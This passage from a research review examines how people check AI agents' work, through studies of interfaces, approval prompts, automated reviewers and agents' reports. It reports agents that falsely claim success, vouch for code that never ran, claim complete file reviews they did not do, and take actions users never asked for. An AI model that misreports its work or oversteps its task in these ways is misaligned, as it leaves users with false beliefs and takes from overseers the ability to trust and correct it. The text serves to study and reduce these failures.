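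*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar et al., 2024) compared a chat interface with two that split the work into parts. One of these showed the model's assumptions and whole plan before any code, and the other went through the task one step at a time. Both let users edit the assumptions and the code. Eighteen experienced analysts each did six tasks, two with each interface. The researchers had chosen tasks that the model always got wrong without help. For example, when asked for the top products by Nivea, it overlooked the company's sub-brands. The researchers told the analysts that their job was to find such mistakes, and recorded each time someone said they were finished while an error remained.

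*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi et al., 2023) reports a study of 17 programmers. Live programming shows a program's computed values beside each line of code and updates them as the programmer edits. Eight programmers had this display, and the other nine had to run the code and add instructions to print the values they wanted to see. In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of letters in a text and settle ties alphabetically, but most of the AI-suggested programs ignored the rule about ties.

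The table shows how often participants accepted faulty work. The figures for *WaitGPT* combine its six faulty tasks. Those for Ferdowsi and colleagues come from the letter-pair task and exclude one programmer who wrote the code from scratch.

| Study | Accepted with the steps open to inspection | Accepted in the comparison condition |
|---|---|---|
| *WaitGPT* | 12 of 36 with the diagram | 15 of 36 with code only |
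| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 10 of 36 with the plan, 8 of 36 step by step | 13 of 36 with chat |
| Ferdowsi and colleagues | 0 of 8 with live values | 3 of 8 without them |

The differences are all in the same direction, but they are small or based on very few people. Neither Kazemitabaar and colleagues nor Ferdowsi and colleagues found a significant difference between their interfaces. An experiment would need roughly 160 tasks per interface to have a good chance of confirming a fall from 13 to 8 in 36. The advantage in *WaitGPT* comes entirely from one task, in which the model had sorted numbers as if they were text. Five of six people noticed this with the diagram, and two of six noticed it without. On the other five faulty tasks, people made 19 correct judgements out of 30 in each condition. Judging a task took about 141 seconds with the diagram and 136 without it, so the diagram did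 not save time overall.

People's impressions improved much more. Ten of the 12 participants in *WaitGPT* reported being more confident that the results were correct, and they rated the diagram as much less demanding than the code. The analysts felt more in control and found the work easier to verify with the two editable interfaces. One analyst reported being more critical of assumptions they could edit and tending to accept those they could not.

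The kind of information people inspected seems to have mattered more than the amount. The sorting error was easy to find because participants could open the table. With live programming, five of the eight programmers found the problem with ties by seeing in the intermediate values that several pairs had the same count. One programmer without the display chose a program partly because, according to a comment at the top, it settled ties alphabetically. The code did not do this. The comment was in effect a false work report, whereas the live values came from running the program.

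In some of the analysts' tools, the model's code sometimes overwrote earlier results or went straight to the answer, leaving no intermediate table to open. Several analysts therefore asked for extra outputs they could check. Another said they would just have to trust the result.

People could not always fix the errors they found. Some programmers with live values recognised that their program was wrong but ran out of time trying to repair it. With the editable interfaces, changing an early step made the system regenerate everything after it and discard the user's later edits, so some analysts avoided such changes.

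### Choosing between an assistant and the interface

These experiments mostly asked people to check an AI's work, whereas users of real software can often choose to do the work themselves. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, studied that choice with 73 undergraduates, who did 16 short tasks in a web application for managing posts and users. One group had only the ordinary interface. Another also had an AI assistant and could use either. The third had both and was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. When the assistant changed something, the application opened the relevant page so the user could see the result.

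Students clicked less when they had the assistant, but they did not finish tasks significantly faster. They clicked about ten times per task with the ordinary interface, eight times when they could choose whether to use the assistant, and six times when the researchers told them to rely on it. The average task took between 47 and 52 seconds in all three groups. Some students gave the assistant many tasks and others hardly used it, even in the group told to rely on it. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in use.

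The researchers had expected students to use the assistant less for risky operations, such as deleting a record, but found no significant relationship between risk and use. Students sent an average of 0.39 messages for each deletion, the same as for each lookup, and 0.25 for each update. This does not show that people ignore risk when they delegate, because a message count does not distinguish someone who carefully specifies which record to delete and checks the page afterwards from someone who types "delete it" and moves on. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the comparison. It may also have mattered that a mistaken deletion in an experiment has no lasting consequences for the student.

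The experiment also did not test whether students noticed the assistant's mistakes. The application checked whether the right operation had run and started the next task automatically when it had, which gave students a sign of success that did not come from the assistant. Opening the changed page is a promising feature, but every student with the assistant had it, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped.

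### From short tasks to long ones

The experiments with language models from 2023 and 2024 are out of date on the mistakes models make. A current model is less likely to sort numbers as text or to remove a cartoon's eyes when asked to remove its nose, as happened in *DirectGPT*. Nobody appears to have repeated these comparisons with current models. The findings about people may be less dated. Participants who knew they were supposed to look for errors, in work that took a few minutes to read, still accepted more than a third of the faulty results in each comparison condition.

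Checking an agent's work is harder for people who leave it to work by itself. The analyses in *WaitGPT* had 3 to 10 operations each, and participants with the diagram took about 26 seconds per operation to reach a judgement. At that pace, checking 200 operations would take almost an hour and a half, so most people would check only a small part and would need to know which part. They would also return to finished work without having watched the diagram grow.

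Some newer tools try to make agents' longer tasks easier to follow. Bai, Huang and Li demonstrated BobFlow, which represents an agent's analysis as a flow of data between operations, because they considered chat too opaque and code too detailed. *AdaLens* (2026) turns a long-running analysis into an interactive storyline that a person can monitor and steer. Such summaries could make checking faster, but they could also leave out the step that went wrong.

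Data analysis is also unusually easy to make visible, because nearly everything the agent does ends up in a table or chart that the user can open. An agent that runs errands changes things in several programs and in other people's inboxes, and a diagram of its work would show only the changes that a designer had thought to include.

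## Tests of agents' reports against the record

The formula for unnoticed failures depends on r, the share of failures that an agent reports as successes. Several studies from 2026 measured r, or something close to it, with results from 3 per cent of failures to more than three quarters. Much of that range comes from differences in the tasks and in the cases the researchers counted.

### Comparing a report with the record

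In roughly the same way, all these studies use the system record to establish what happened, turn the agent's account into a statement that can be true or false, and compare the two. In the meeting example, the researchers would give the agent a test calendar and a test mailbox. Once the agent had finished, a short program would look up the date of the meeting and count the notices. If the meeting is on Friday but there are no notices, the task has failed. "Done" is then a false success, while "I moved the meeting but couldn't notify anyone" is an honest failure. An agent can also wrongly describe a finished task as unfinished.

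The program checks only what its author thought to check. If it checked the calendar but not the mailbox, it would count "Done" as correct.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether language models could tell from a conversation if an agent had succeeded. It tried five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several sets of instructions. The best combination had a 0.64 chance of rating a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The three models examined more closely tended to accept conversations that contained phrases such as "has been processed", whether or not the agent had succeeded. Giving the models the full specification of the task did not help. Newer models may do better, but the result shows why researchers establish what happened before they read the agent's report.

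### False success

Advani examined two collections of published test runs. The larger comes from tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. An agent talks to a simulated customer and makes changes in a database. The software then compares the final state with the correct one. Agents based on eight models from around the start of 2026 produced 9,876 conversations, of which 1,730 ended in failure.

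Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" and "has been" counted as claims of success, and phrases such as "I'm unable to" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person counted as admissions. Messages with both or neither counted as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases, so r is about 36 per cent, or 56 per cent if every ambiguous message was also misleading. About 6 per cent of all conversations ended in a false success.

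Human labels agreed with the automatic ones in 91.5 per cent of 200 cases. But a message can be accurate even when the task failed. If an agent gives a refund that the company's rules forbid, the final state is wrong, but "your refund has been processed" is true. Advani's method counts this message as a false success, although it does not mislead the customer about the refund.

The rate of false success reports varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13 per cent of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 per cent. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but when it falsely reported success, it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

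The share of failures that were false successes also varied by task. It was 45 per cent for the airline and 47 per cent for the shop, but only 3 per cent for the phone company. In the phone tasks, the simulated customer also controls part of the system and can see whether the problem is gone. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false success. If so, keeping the result visible to the user could make agents' reports more accurate as well as easier to check. But the evidence comes from one group of tasks with 15 false successes, and those tasks also differ from the airline and shop tasks in other ways.

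The second collection comes from AppWorld, in which agents write code to use simulated email, calendar, payment, music and shopping apps. An agent can end a task by writing "success" or "fail" in a database, so its report needs no interpretation. Advani's set contains 1,879 failed tasks in which the agent recorded one of these verdicts. The agents marked 1,425 of them as successes and 454 as failures, a false success rate of 75.8 per cent.

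That figure depends heavily on which runs Advani kept. The full collection has 8,190 runs by four designs of agent. Two of the designs never wrote "fail" in 4,680 runs, and Advani excluded them because, in Advani's view, their verdicts carried no information. Advani also excluded runs in which the agent stopped partway without writing a verdict, including 1,042 by the two remaining designs. Counting those 1,042 as failures lowers the share of failures reported as successes from 76 to 49 per cent. Including the two excluded designs would raise the share again by an unknown amount, because they wrote "success" 2,602 times and some of those verdicts must have been false.

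Of the 2,014 "success" verdicts from the two designs that Advani kept, 1,425 (71 per cent) were wrong. This is partly because the older models used, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, failed at most of the tasks, so the share is probably lower for current models.

The agents were most likely to report a failure as a success when the task was easy. They did so in 88 per cent of failures at the lowest level of difficulty and 70 per cent at the highest. This is a problem for users, who have the least reason to check a task that looks easy.

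An agent can also skip part of a task without the omission showing in the result. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which agents had to review a set of files, some with planted defects. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent never opened at least one required file. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 per cent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents were more likely to miss planted defects in runs with such claims than in runs where they opened every file. The record here is a list of the files the agent opened, which a program could show to the user with almost no extra work.

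Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents to order, compares the builders' final reports with logs of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs. Twenty-one reports are too few to show that admissions are always accurate, but the results support concentrating checks on reports of success.

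### Progress during a task

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether models can tell users how far they have got with a task. They used the phone company tasks from tau2-bench and told each agent to end every message to the customer with one of four labels. The labels meant that the agent was still gathering information, was ready to act but had changed nothing, had changed something but not finished, or had finished.

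To score a label, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the software and read the software's state before looking at the label. If the agent had changed nothing, the state could not show whether it was still gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either label. Four of the eleven models that did the full set of tasks usually left the label out. The table shows the percentage of checks at which four generations of OpenAI's models gave the right label.

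| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol often wrapped its messages in a data format that the scoring program could not read, and GPT-6 Astra always did. Their figures come from rescoring the messages with the wrapper removed. Under the strict rules, GPT-6 Astra scored zero at every stage, so a real program that expected the label in the agreed place would have received nothing usable from it.

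The older models' mid-task errors mostly understated progress. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90 per cent of the readable wrong labels were for a stage that the task had already left, and the rest were for completion, too early. Errors also clustered within conversations. In two thirds of the conversations with at least two mid-task checks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 got every such check wrong, and most of these conversations concerned phones with several faults. The models may have been labelling the next repair, for which they were "ready", instead of the whole task, but Wang and colleagues did not establish the cause.

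GPT-6 Astra's errors after completion also understated progress. It never announced completion at the 42 checks where the customer had not yet indicated that the problem was solved, or at the 18 that followed a transfer to a human colleague, and these account for 60 of its 70 errors. Waiting for the customer to confirm a repair is sensible, so the score of 48.1 per cent makes the model look worse than it was. An agent that reports completion late may waste some of the user's time, but it does not leave the user believing that a failed task succeeded.

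Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support, which let them ask for a label at any point. Most models again did worse mid-task than at the end, but mainly because they left out the label or took the next action instead of reporting. Telling the models the true stage did not generally help, so not knowing the stage was probably not the main problem in this test.

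One example the researchers give of the scripted tasks is a request to move a meeting and then notify the participants. Halfway through, the agent has moved the meeting but has not notified anyone. In one experiment, the researchers tested nine models at the halfway point of such tasks under two conditions. In the first, the model had the tool for the remaining step and was responsible for using it. In the second, the researchers removed the tool and added a note that another system would handle the step. The task was equally unfinished in both, but the share of responses labelled "completed" rose from 6.2 per cent in the first condition to 64.4 per cent in the second.

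The rate rose for all nine models. In a follow-up that varied the conditions separately, removing the tool and reassigning the step each tended to raise the rate. A model may have used "completed" to mean that it had nothing left to do, which would reasonably describe its own part, but a user who reads "completed" will still think that everyone knows about Friday. This is likely in practice, because agents often lack a tool for part of a task or hand part of it to another program.

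Asking the agent again may not help. In a further test, Wang and colleagues took cases in which six models had wrongly labelled an unfinished task as complete and asked the models directly what stage the task had reached. All 820 answers repeated the error. The question gave the models no new evidence, just as a user gives an agent none by only asking "Are you sure?"

A status shown by the software, such as "finished", can look like a system record but only repeat the model's own report, so it is not always better evidence. Wang and colleagues examined 17 agent frameworks, the programs that run a model in a loop, and found that 13 rely on a signal from the model to decide when to stop. In one run without a simulated customer, the task required an internet speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the model called the function that ends the task and the program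 stopped. OpenHands, an open-source program for coding agents, marks a task as finished whenever the model replies in text without taking another action, although it has a separate status for being stuck.

### Unfaithful claims in coding reports

A report can be wrong in detail even when the task succeeds. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real conversations with coding agents, and compared each report with the logs of the work before it. They called a claim unfaithful if the system record contradicted it or did not support it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24 per cent), and 100 of those reports contained more than one.

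The researchers did not call a claim unfaithful just because the agent had not tested it. They left some claims unresolved for lack of evidence, so the true share of unfaithful claims could be higher. The developers had chosen to publish their logs and worked on public projects, so the results may not hold for other programmers or for errands such as booking travel. The figure also includes small errors in reports of successful work, so it is not a value for r.

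To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims into four categories with eleven subtypes. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| What the agent misreported | Claims | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the task | 235 (69.3%) | Parts left undone (110), conditions not handled (71), a partial check taken as proof (56) | The agent said a plugin should start normally after testing it with a stand-in for the real program, and it hung |
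| Observations | 45 (13.3%) | Results of checks (21), actions (13), quantities (11) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unproven causes (25), incorrect rules (17) | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it |
| What the evidence applies to | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object (13), wrong version (12), wrong source (3) | The agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a check of the old one |

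These proportions describe errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users discover a false claim of success when the software breaks, but a false explanation may never cause visible trouble. Overstated success therefore probably makes up less than 69.3 per cent of all unfaithful claims.

In one case, the task was to update an existing pull request, which is a proposal to add a set of changes to a project. A pull request follows one branch, a named line of versions, and changes only when someone sends new work to that branch. This one followed a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, and sent the result to a new branch in the main project. It reported "Done", although the pull request had not changed.

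The agent had merged the changes, the tests had passed and the upload had succeeded, but the work had gone to the wrong place, so the pull request had not changed. The tests could not have revealed this because they checked the code, not where it was uploaded. A user who read the trace would have seen a series of successful steps.

The user found the error by looking at the pull request, which still showed conflicts with the main project. When the user questioned the report, the agent looked up which branch the pull request followed and sent the work to a branch of that name, but again in the main project, so the pull request did not change. The agent then realised that it needed the contributor's copy, sent the work there, and confirmed that the pull request now contained the work and had no conflicts. It would have caught the error at the start if it had checked the pull request, which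 was what the user cared about, just as opening the calendar shows whether the meeting has moved.

### The cost of a challenged report

After a user challenged a report, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three messages and about five and a half minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. The work included checking the claim, correcting the report, and often finishing or repairing the task.

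The minutes cover the time the model spent responding or running tools. They leave out the gaps before the user's messages, when the user might have been reading, testing or doing something else, so they do not measure the user's effort. In the earlier illustration of when checking is worthwhile, catching a failure saved the user a full hour. If fixing the failure takes 12.71 minutes of that hour, a check is worth about 1.9 minutes instead of 2.4.

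Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40 per cent of their messages in these cases, compared with 18 per cent in other conversations. Some of them were probably annoyed that the software still did not work, and the study could not separate this from annoyance at the report. How often users complain about misreporting in logs of everyday use is a separate question, because they can complain only about errors they notice.

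### Detecting unfaithful claims automatically

Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector to find unfaithful claims before a user relies on them. It uses GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the eleven subtypes. The program reads a report and the log of the work that preceded it, picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the log, and gives a verdict with the evidence and a reason.

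On 2,356 claims that the researchers had already judged, the detector flagged 86.98 per cent of the unfaithful ones, and 90.93 per cent of its flags were correct. These rates imply that about 480 claims were unfaithful, and that the detector caught roughly 420 of them, missed about 60, and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful ones. When the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71 per cent, and 78.75 per cent of its flags were correct.

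In one report, for example, an agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more items load as the user scrolls down. The code loaded more only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this and the simpler request did not. In one of its false alarms, FaithDetector flagged a claim that installing some software had created a certain file, because nobody had confirmed that the file was there. The installation had succeeded and normally creates that file.

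The detection rate may overstate how well the detector works. It covers only claims that the researchers had extracted and could settle, and they acknowledge that their own judgements may share errors with the detector's. The detector also needs a log that contains the relevant evidence. If a calendar program does not record whether it sent notices, the detector cannot use the log to check a claim that it did.

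Advani built a much faster detector that counts words and pairs of words in a conversation and takes about a thousandth of a second. It scored about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data, compared with 0.64 for the best language model. But it picks up how false successes tend to be worded and doesn't check whether a claim is true. Its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse.

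Advani also reports that, when each method flags a tenth of the conversations, the detector catches 72 per cent of false successes and the best language model catches 13 per cent. This comparison is unfair to the language model. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7 per cent of the conversations in the detector's test and about 45 per cent in the language model's test. Even a perfect method that flagged a tenth of the conversations in the language model's test could have caught no more than about 22 per cent of the false successes.

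A detector helps only if someone acts on what it finds. Yang and colleagues did not test whether showing the flags to developers changes which work they accept, or how much time the false alarms take. They also suggest that agents write more limited reports. The plugin's agent, for example, could have said that the plugin started with a stand-in but that starting it in the real program had not yet been checked. The user would then know what to check next, but the researchers have not tested how such reports affect users either.

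### Unfaithful claims and deception

A claim can be unfaithful whatever the model intended. Deceiving someone usually means saying something one believes to be false in order to mislead them. The agent that sent its work to the wrong branch may have had no information about the mistake until it looked.

Some cases are more suspicious. In *AgentSWE*, the model Qwen3.6 described a research agent it had built as validated, with working citations, one round after it had received an evaluation showing that none of the citations matched. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, some claims of a complete review contradicted information the model had. But a model can fail to use information it has, as the people in the phaser experiment did when they tried the other accumulator even though the panel showed that it could not help.

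Whether an agent failed to check its work or was trying to mislead matters more to whoever has to fix the problem than to the user, who ends up with the same false belief either way. Requiring the agent to cite evidence for each claim may be enough if it simply failed to check. An agent trying to mislead could cite only favorable evidence or invent it, so the user would need records that the model did not write.

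Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an automated audit of the model's behaviour. The model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

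Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, quotes results from Anthropic's tests of how honestly models summarise their coding work. It reports that 4.6 per cent of summaries by the earlier Claude Fable 5 were dishonest, compared with 65.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If r fell by the same proportion, there would be about one-fourteenth as many unnoticed failures without any change to the interface. But a laboratory's test of coding summaries does not measure r for a user's own errands. The 37 per cent that Yang and colleagues found in ordinary coding work comes from different agents and a different standard, so the figures cannot show how much of the improvement reaches users.

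## Experiments on checking before the agent acts

An accurate report comes too late if the agent has already emailed the wrong people or deleted the wrong folder. An agent can involve the user earlier by showing a plan, asking a clarifying question, or asking the user to allow or refuse a single action (an approval prompt). The table shows how each check could help or fail when a user wants to move a meeting and tell the participants.

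| Check | An error it could prevent | An error it could not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The plan has no step for telling the participants | The plan has that step, but the agent turns notifications off when it carries it out |
| Clarifying question | The user has two meetings on Thursday, and the agent would have moved the wrong one | The agent finds only one of the two meetings, so it doesn't ask |
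| Approval prompt | The prompt shows that the agent is about to move the meeting without notifying anyone | The agent never tries to send a separate notice, so no prompt about it appears |

### Reviewing a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people get better results from an agent when they take part in its work. The 248 participants did the same six tasks in a simulation: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. One group left everything to the agent. Another could edit its plan before it started, a third could approve or correct each action, and a fourth could do both. The agent used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was faulty and three for which it was correct.

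The table gives the percentage of correct results for the three most informative tasks and for all six together.

| Task | Agent alone | User could edit the plan | User could correct actions | User could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (faulty plan) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| All six tasks | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

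The currency task required two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so one transaction never happened. Users could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. Checking the actions did not help, because users could only approve or correct the actions the agent proposed and could not add a step once the work had begun.

The plan for the alarm task was already correct, and participants who could edit it made the results worse. Across the six tasks, participants deleted steps about twice as often as they added them, and the average quality of the plans fell slightly.

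For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, so reviewing the plan could not have revealed the mistake. People who could correct the agent's actions did better, but more than three quarters of them still ended up with the wrong trip.

Even when the agent's plan had the highest quality rating, the result was wrong in 235 of 717 cases (33 per cent). In about half of those failures, the agent chose the right actions but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action. A current model would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but a plan with the step "book a hotel" still doesn't show the user which hotel the agent will book.

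Across all six tasks, user involvement did not significantly change the share of correct results, but it made the work more demanding and people less confident.

Participants were poor at recognising which plans were faulty. The published averages imply that those who could not edit the plans distrusted faulty and correct ones at the same rate, about 13 per cent. Some of the trust in faulty plans was reasonable, because the agent working alone paid the credit card bill correctly 78 per cent of the time despite a faulty plan. But the currency plan failed every time unless someone edited it, and more than 80 per cent of those who could not edit it still trusted it.

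He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they looked plausible. They were neatly numbered and covered most of each request. One participant mostly kept the original plans because "they looked fine". The currency plan mentioned both transactions, but users could see the fault only if they remembered from the tutorial that one step could produce only one action. This fits Kieras's conclusion that a mental model helps when people can infer exact steps from it. The researchers propose showing the predicted action beside each step, which would make the missing transaction visible before the agent started.

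### Asking a clarifying question

A clarifying question focuses the user on one open point, so it takes less effort to review than a plan. But it only helps if the agent recognises that something is unclear and the user's answer resolves it.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (November 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues studied what stops an agent before an irreversible change. Under their rule, an agent may act only if, for each assumption behind the action, it has seen that the assumption is true, the user has settled the point, or the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but there are two reservations in that name.

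The researchers gave 16 such tasks to 36 older agents and varied what the search showed. When it listed both matching records, the agents went ahead without asking in 20 per cent of runs. When it listed one record but gave the total as two, they went ahead in 54 per cent. When it listed one and left out any sign of the other, they went ahead in 79 per cent, almost the same as when only one record existed. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never went ahead when the search listed or counted the second record. When it did neither, they went ahead in 93 to 100 per cent of runs.

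Zhao and colleagues also proved that better judgement cannot solve this last problem. If everything the agent can look up is the same whether one or two records match, the agent has no basis for asking more often when two match. Telling it to be careful makes it hesitate equally in both cases, so the user either gets an unnecessary question when one record matches or isn't asked when two do.

Users can help by stating what they believe, at least about the item they want to change. When a user asked an agent to delete a folder that contained one file, adding "It is empty" gave the agent a claim to check. In tasks of this kind, older agents went ahead in 67 per cent of runs without such statements and 28 per cent with them. But when users wrongly said that only one record matched, the agents went ahead more often, in 78 per cent of runs rather than 65.

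The researchers then tested whole conversations by adding a second customer with the same name and zip code to a simulated shop. When the shop's software returned the other customer's account first, 13 older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in about a fifth.

These two newer models still made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. In ten cases, the customer's reply did not distinguish between the two accounts. In the other four, the agent had described an account as verified, and the customer told it to continue. None of the 14 changes followed an answer that singled out an account. A question therefore helps only if the answer can distinguish between the accounts, so asking again for a name and zip code is useless when both customers share them.

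A different lookup prevented the errors. When two customers matched, the software asked for a street address and returned an account only if the address was right. The older agents then never changed the wrong account, and they completed 66.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 66.0 per cent when only one customer matched. This design rules out wrong changes if the customer knows the address and gives it truthfully. A language model played the customers, so the experiment did not test how carefully real people would read such a question.

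If a user has two project meetings on Thursday and the agent asks, "Do you mean the project meeting?", the agent can't tell from a "yes" which one the user means. Asking "The one at ten or the one at two?" would identify the meeting, but it would still be unclear whether the agent will notify the participants.

### Approving each action

An approval prompt appears closest to the action, so it can show details that a plan leaves out, but it also interrupts the user most often. People may stop paying close attention after many prompts, which is known as approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard this fatigue as a central weakness of asking about every action.

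Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment on the problem. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a separate model that reviews actions and blocks those it judges destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic sells the product, and published the results in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode the default for many customers. In October it announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

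A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the reviewer had allowed, so combining both would have stopped 943.

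About 17 per cent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two groups are different people, and those who get through 50 prompts may simply click faster. Even the early figure is low, so fatigue within a session cannot explain most of the missed commands.

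The testers had little to lose because they were not protecting their own work, so they might have been more careful at home. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic does not give a false alarm rate for this experiment.

According to Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer at that time blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic called auto mode arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in the August article it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

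The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. Another model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

These results concern dangerous actions. Moving a meeting without telling anyone is an ordinary mistake, and a reviewer that looks for destructive commands would have no reason to block it.

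### What the prompt tells the user

People may miss a bad action because they don't read the prompt or because it doesn't contain the information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied what the prompt showed. In one scenario, the user has said that an auditor should receive only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file, which seems fine unless the prompt shows that the file was built from the full invoice records.

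Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, and half of the requests would have broken one of the user's restrictions. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
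| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Adding information accounted for most of the improvement. Stating the consequence may be better than giving people a log to work through, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the share of unsafe requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

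Reading the prompts also takes time. Anthropic says that developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, and at 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes. The company also says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with the permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because these are all reports of problems, they can't be used to estimate how often approval prompts work.

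### What an approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of approval prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. These rates alone support neither the claim that people read plans nor the claim that they approve prompts without reading them. The experiment with the testers gives some support to the second claim.

An approval rate depends on how many of the actions were acceptable. If 3 per cent of commands and 39 per cent of plans were unsuitable, a perfect reviewer would produce these approval rates, but so would someone who rejected the same shares at random without reading anything. The company says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

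*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a way to test the inference, because Yan knew which actions went beyond the task. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

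The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones and allowed 94 per cent of the necessary ones. Overall, they approved about 73 per cent of prompts. If they behaved the same way when only one action in 100 was unrequested, they would approve about 94 per cent, which is close to the 93 per cent that Anthropic's earlier article gave for Claude Code. People can therefore approve more than 90 per cent of prompts and still block most unrequested actions.

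Yan's participants were also selective. Thirty of the 34 allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some approvals were probably not mistakes, because people may welcome help they did not ask for.

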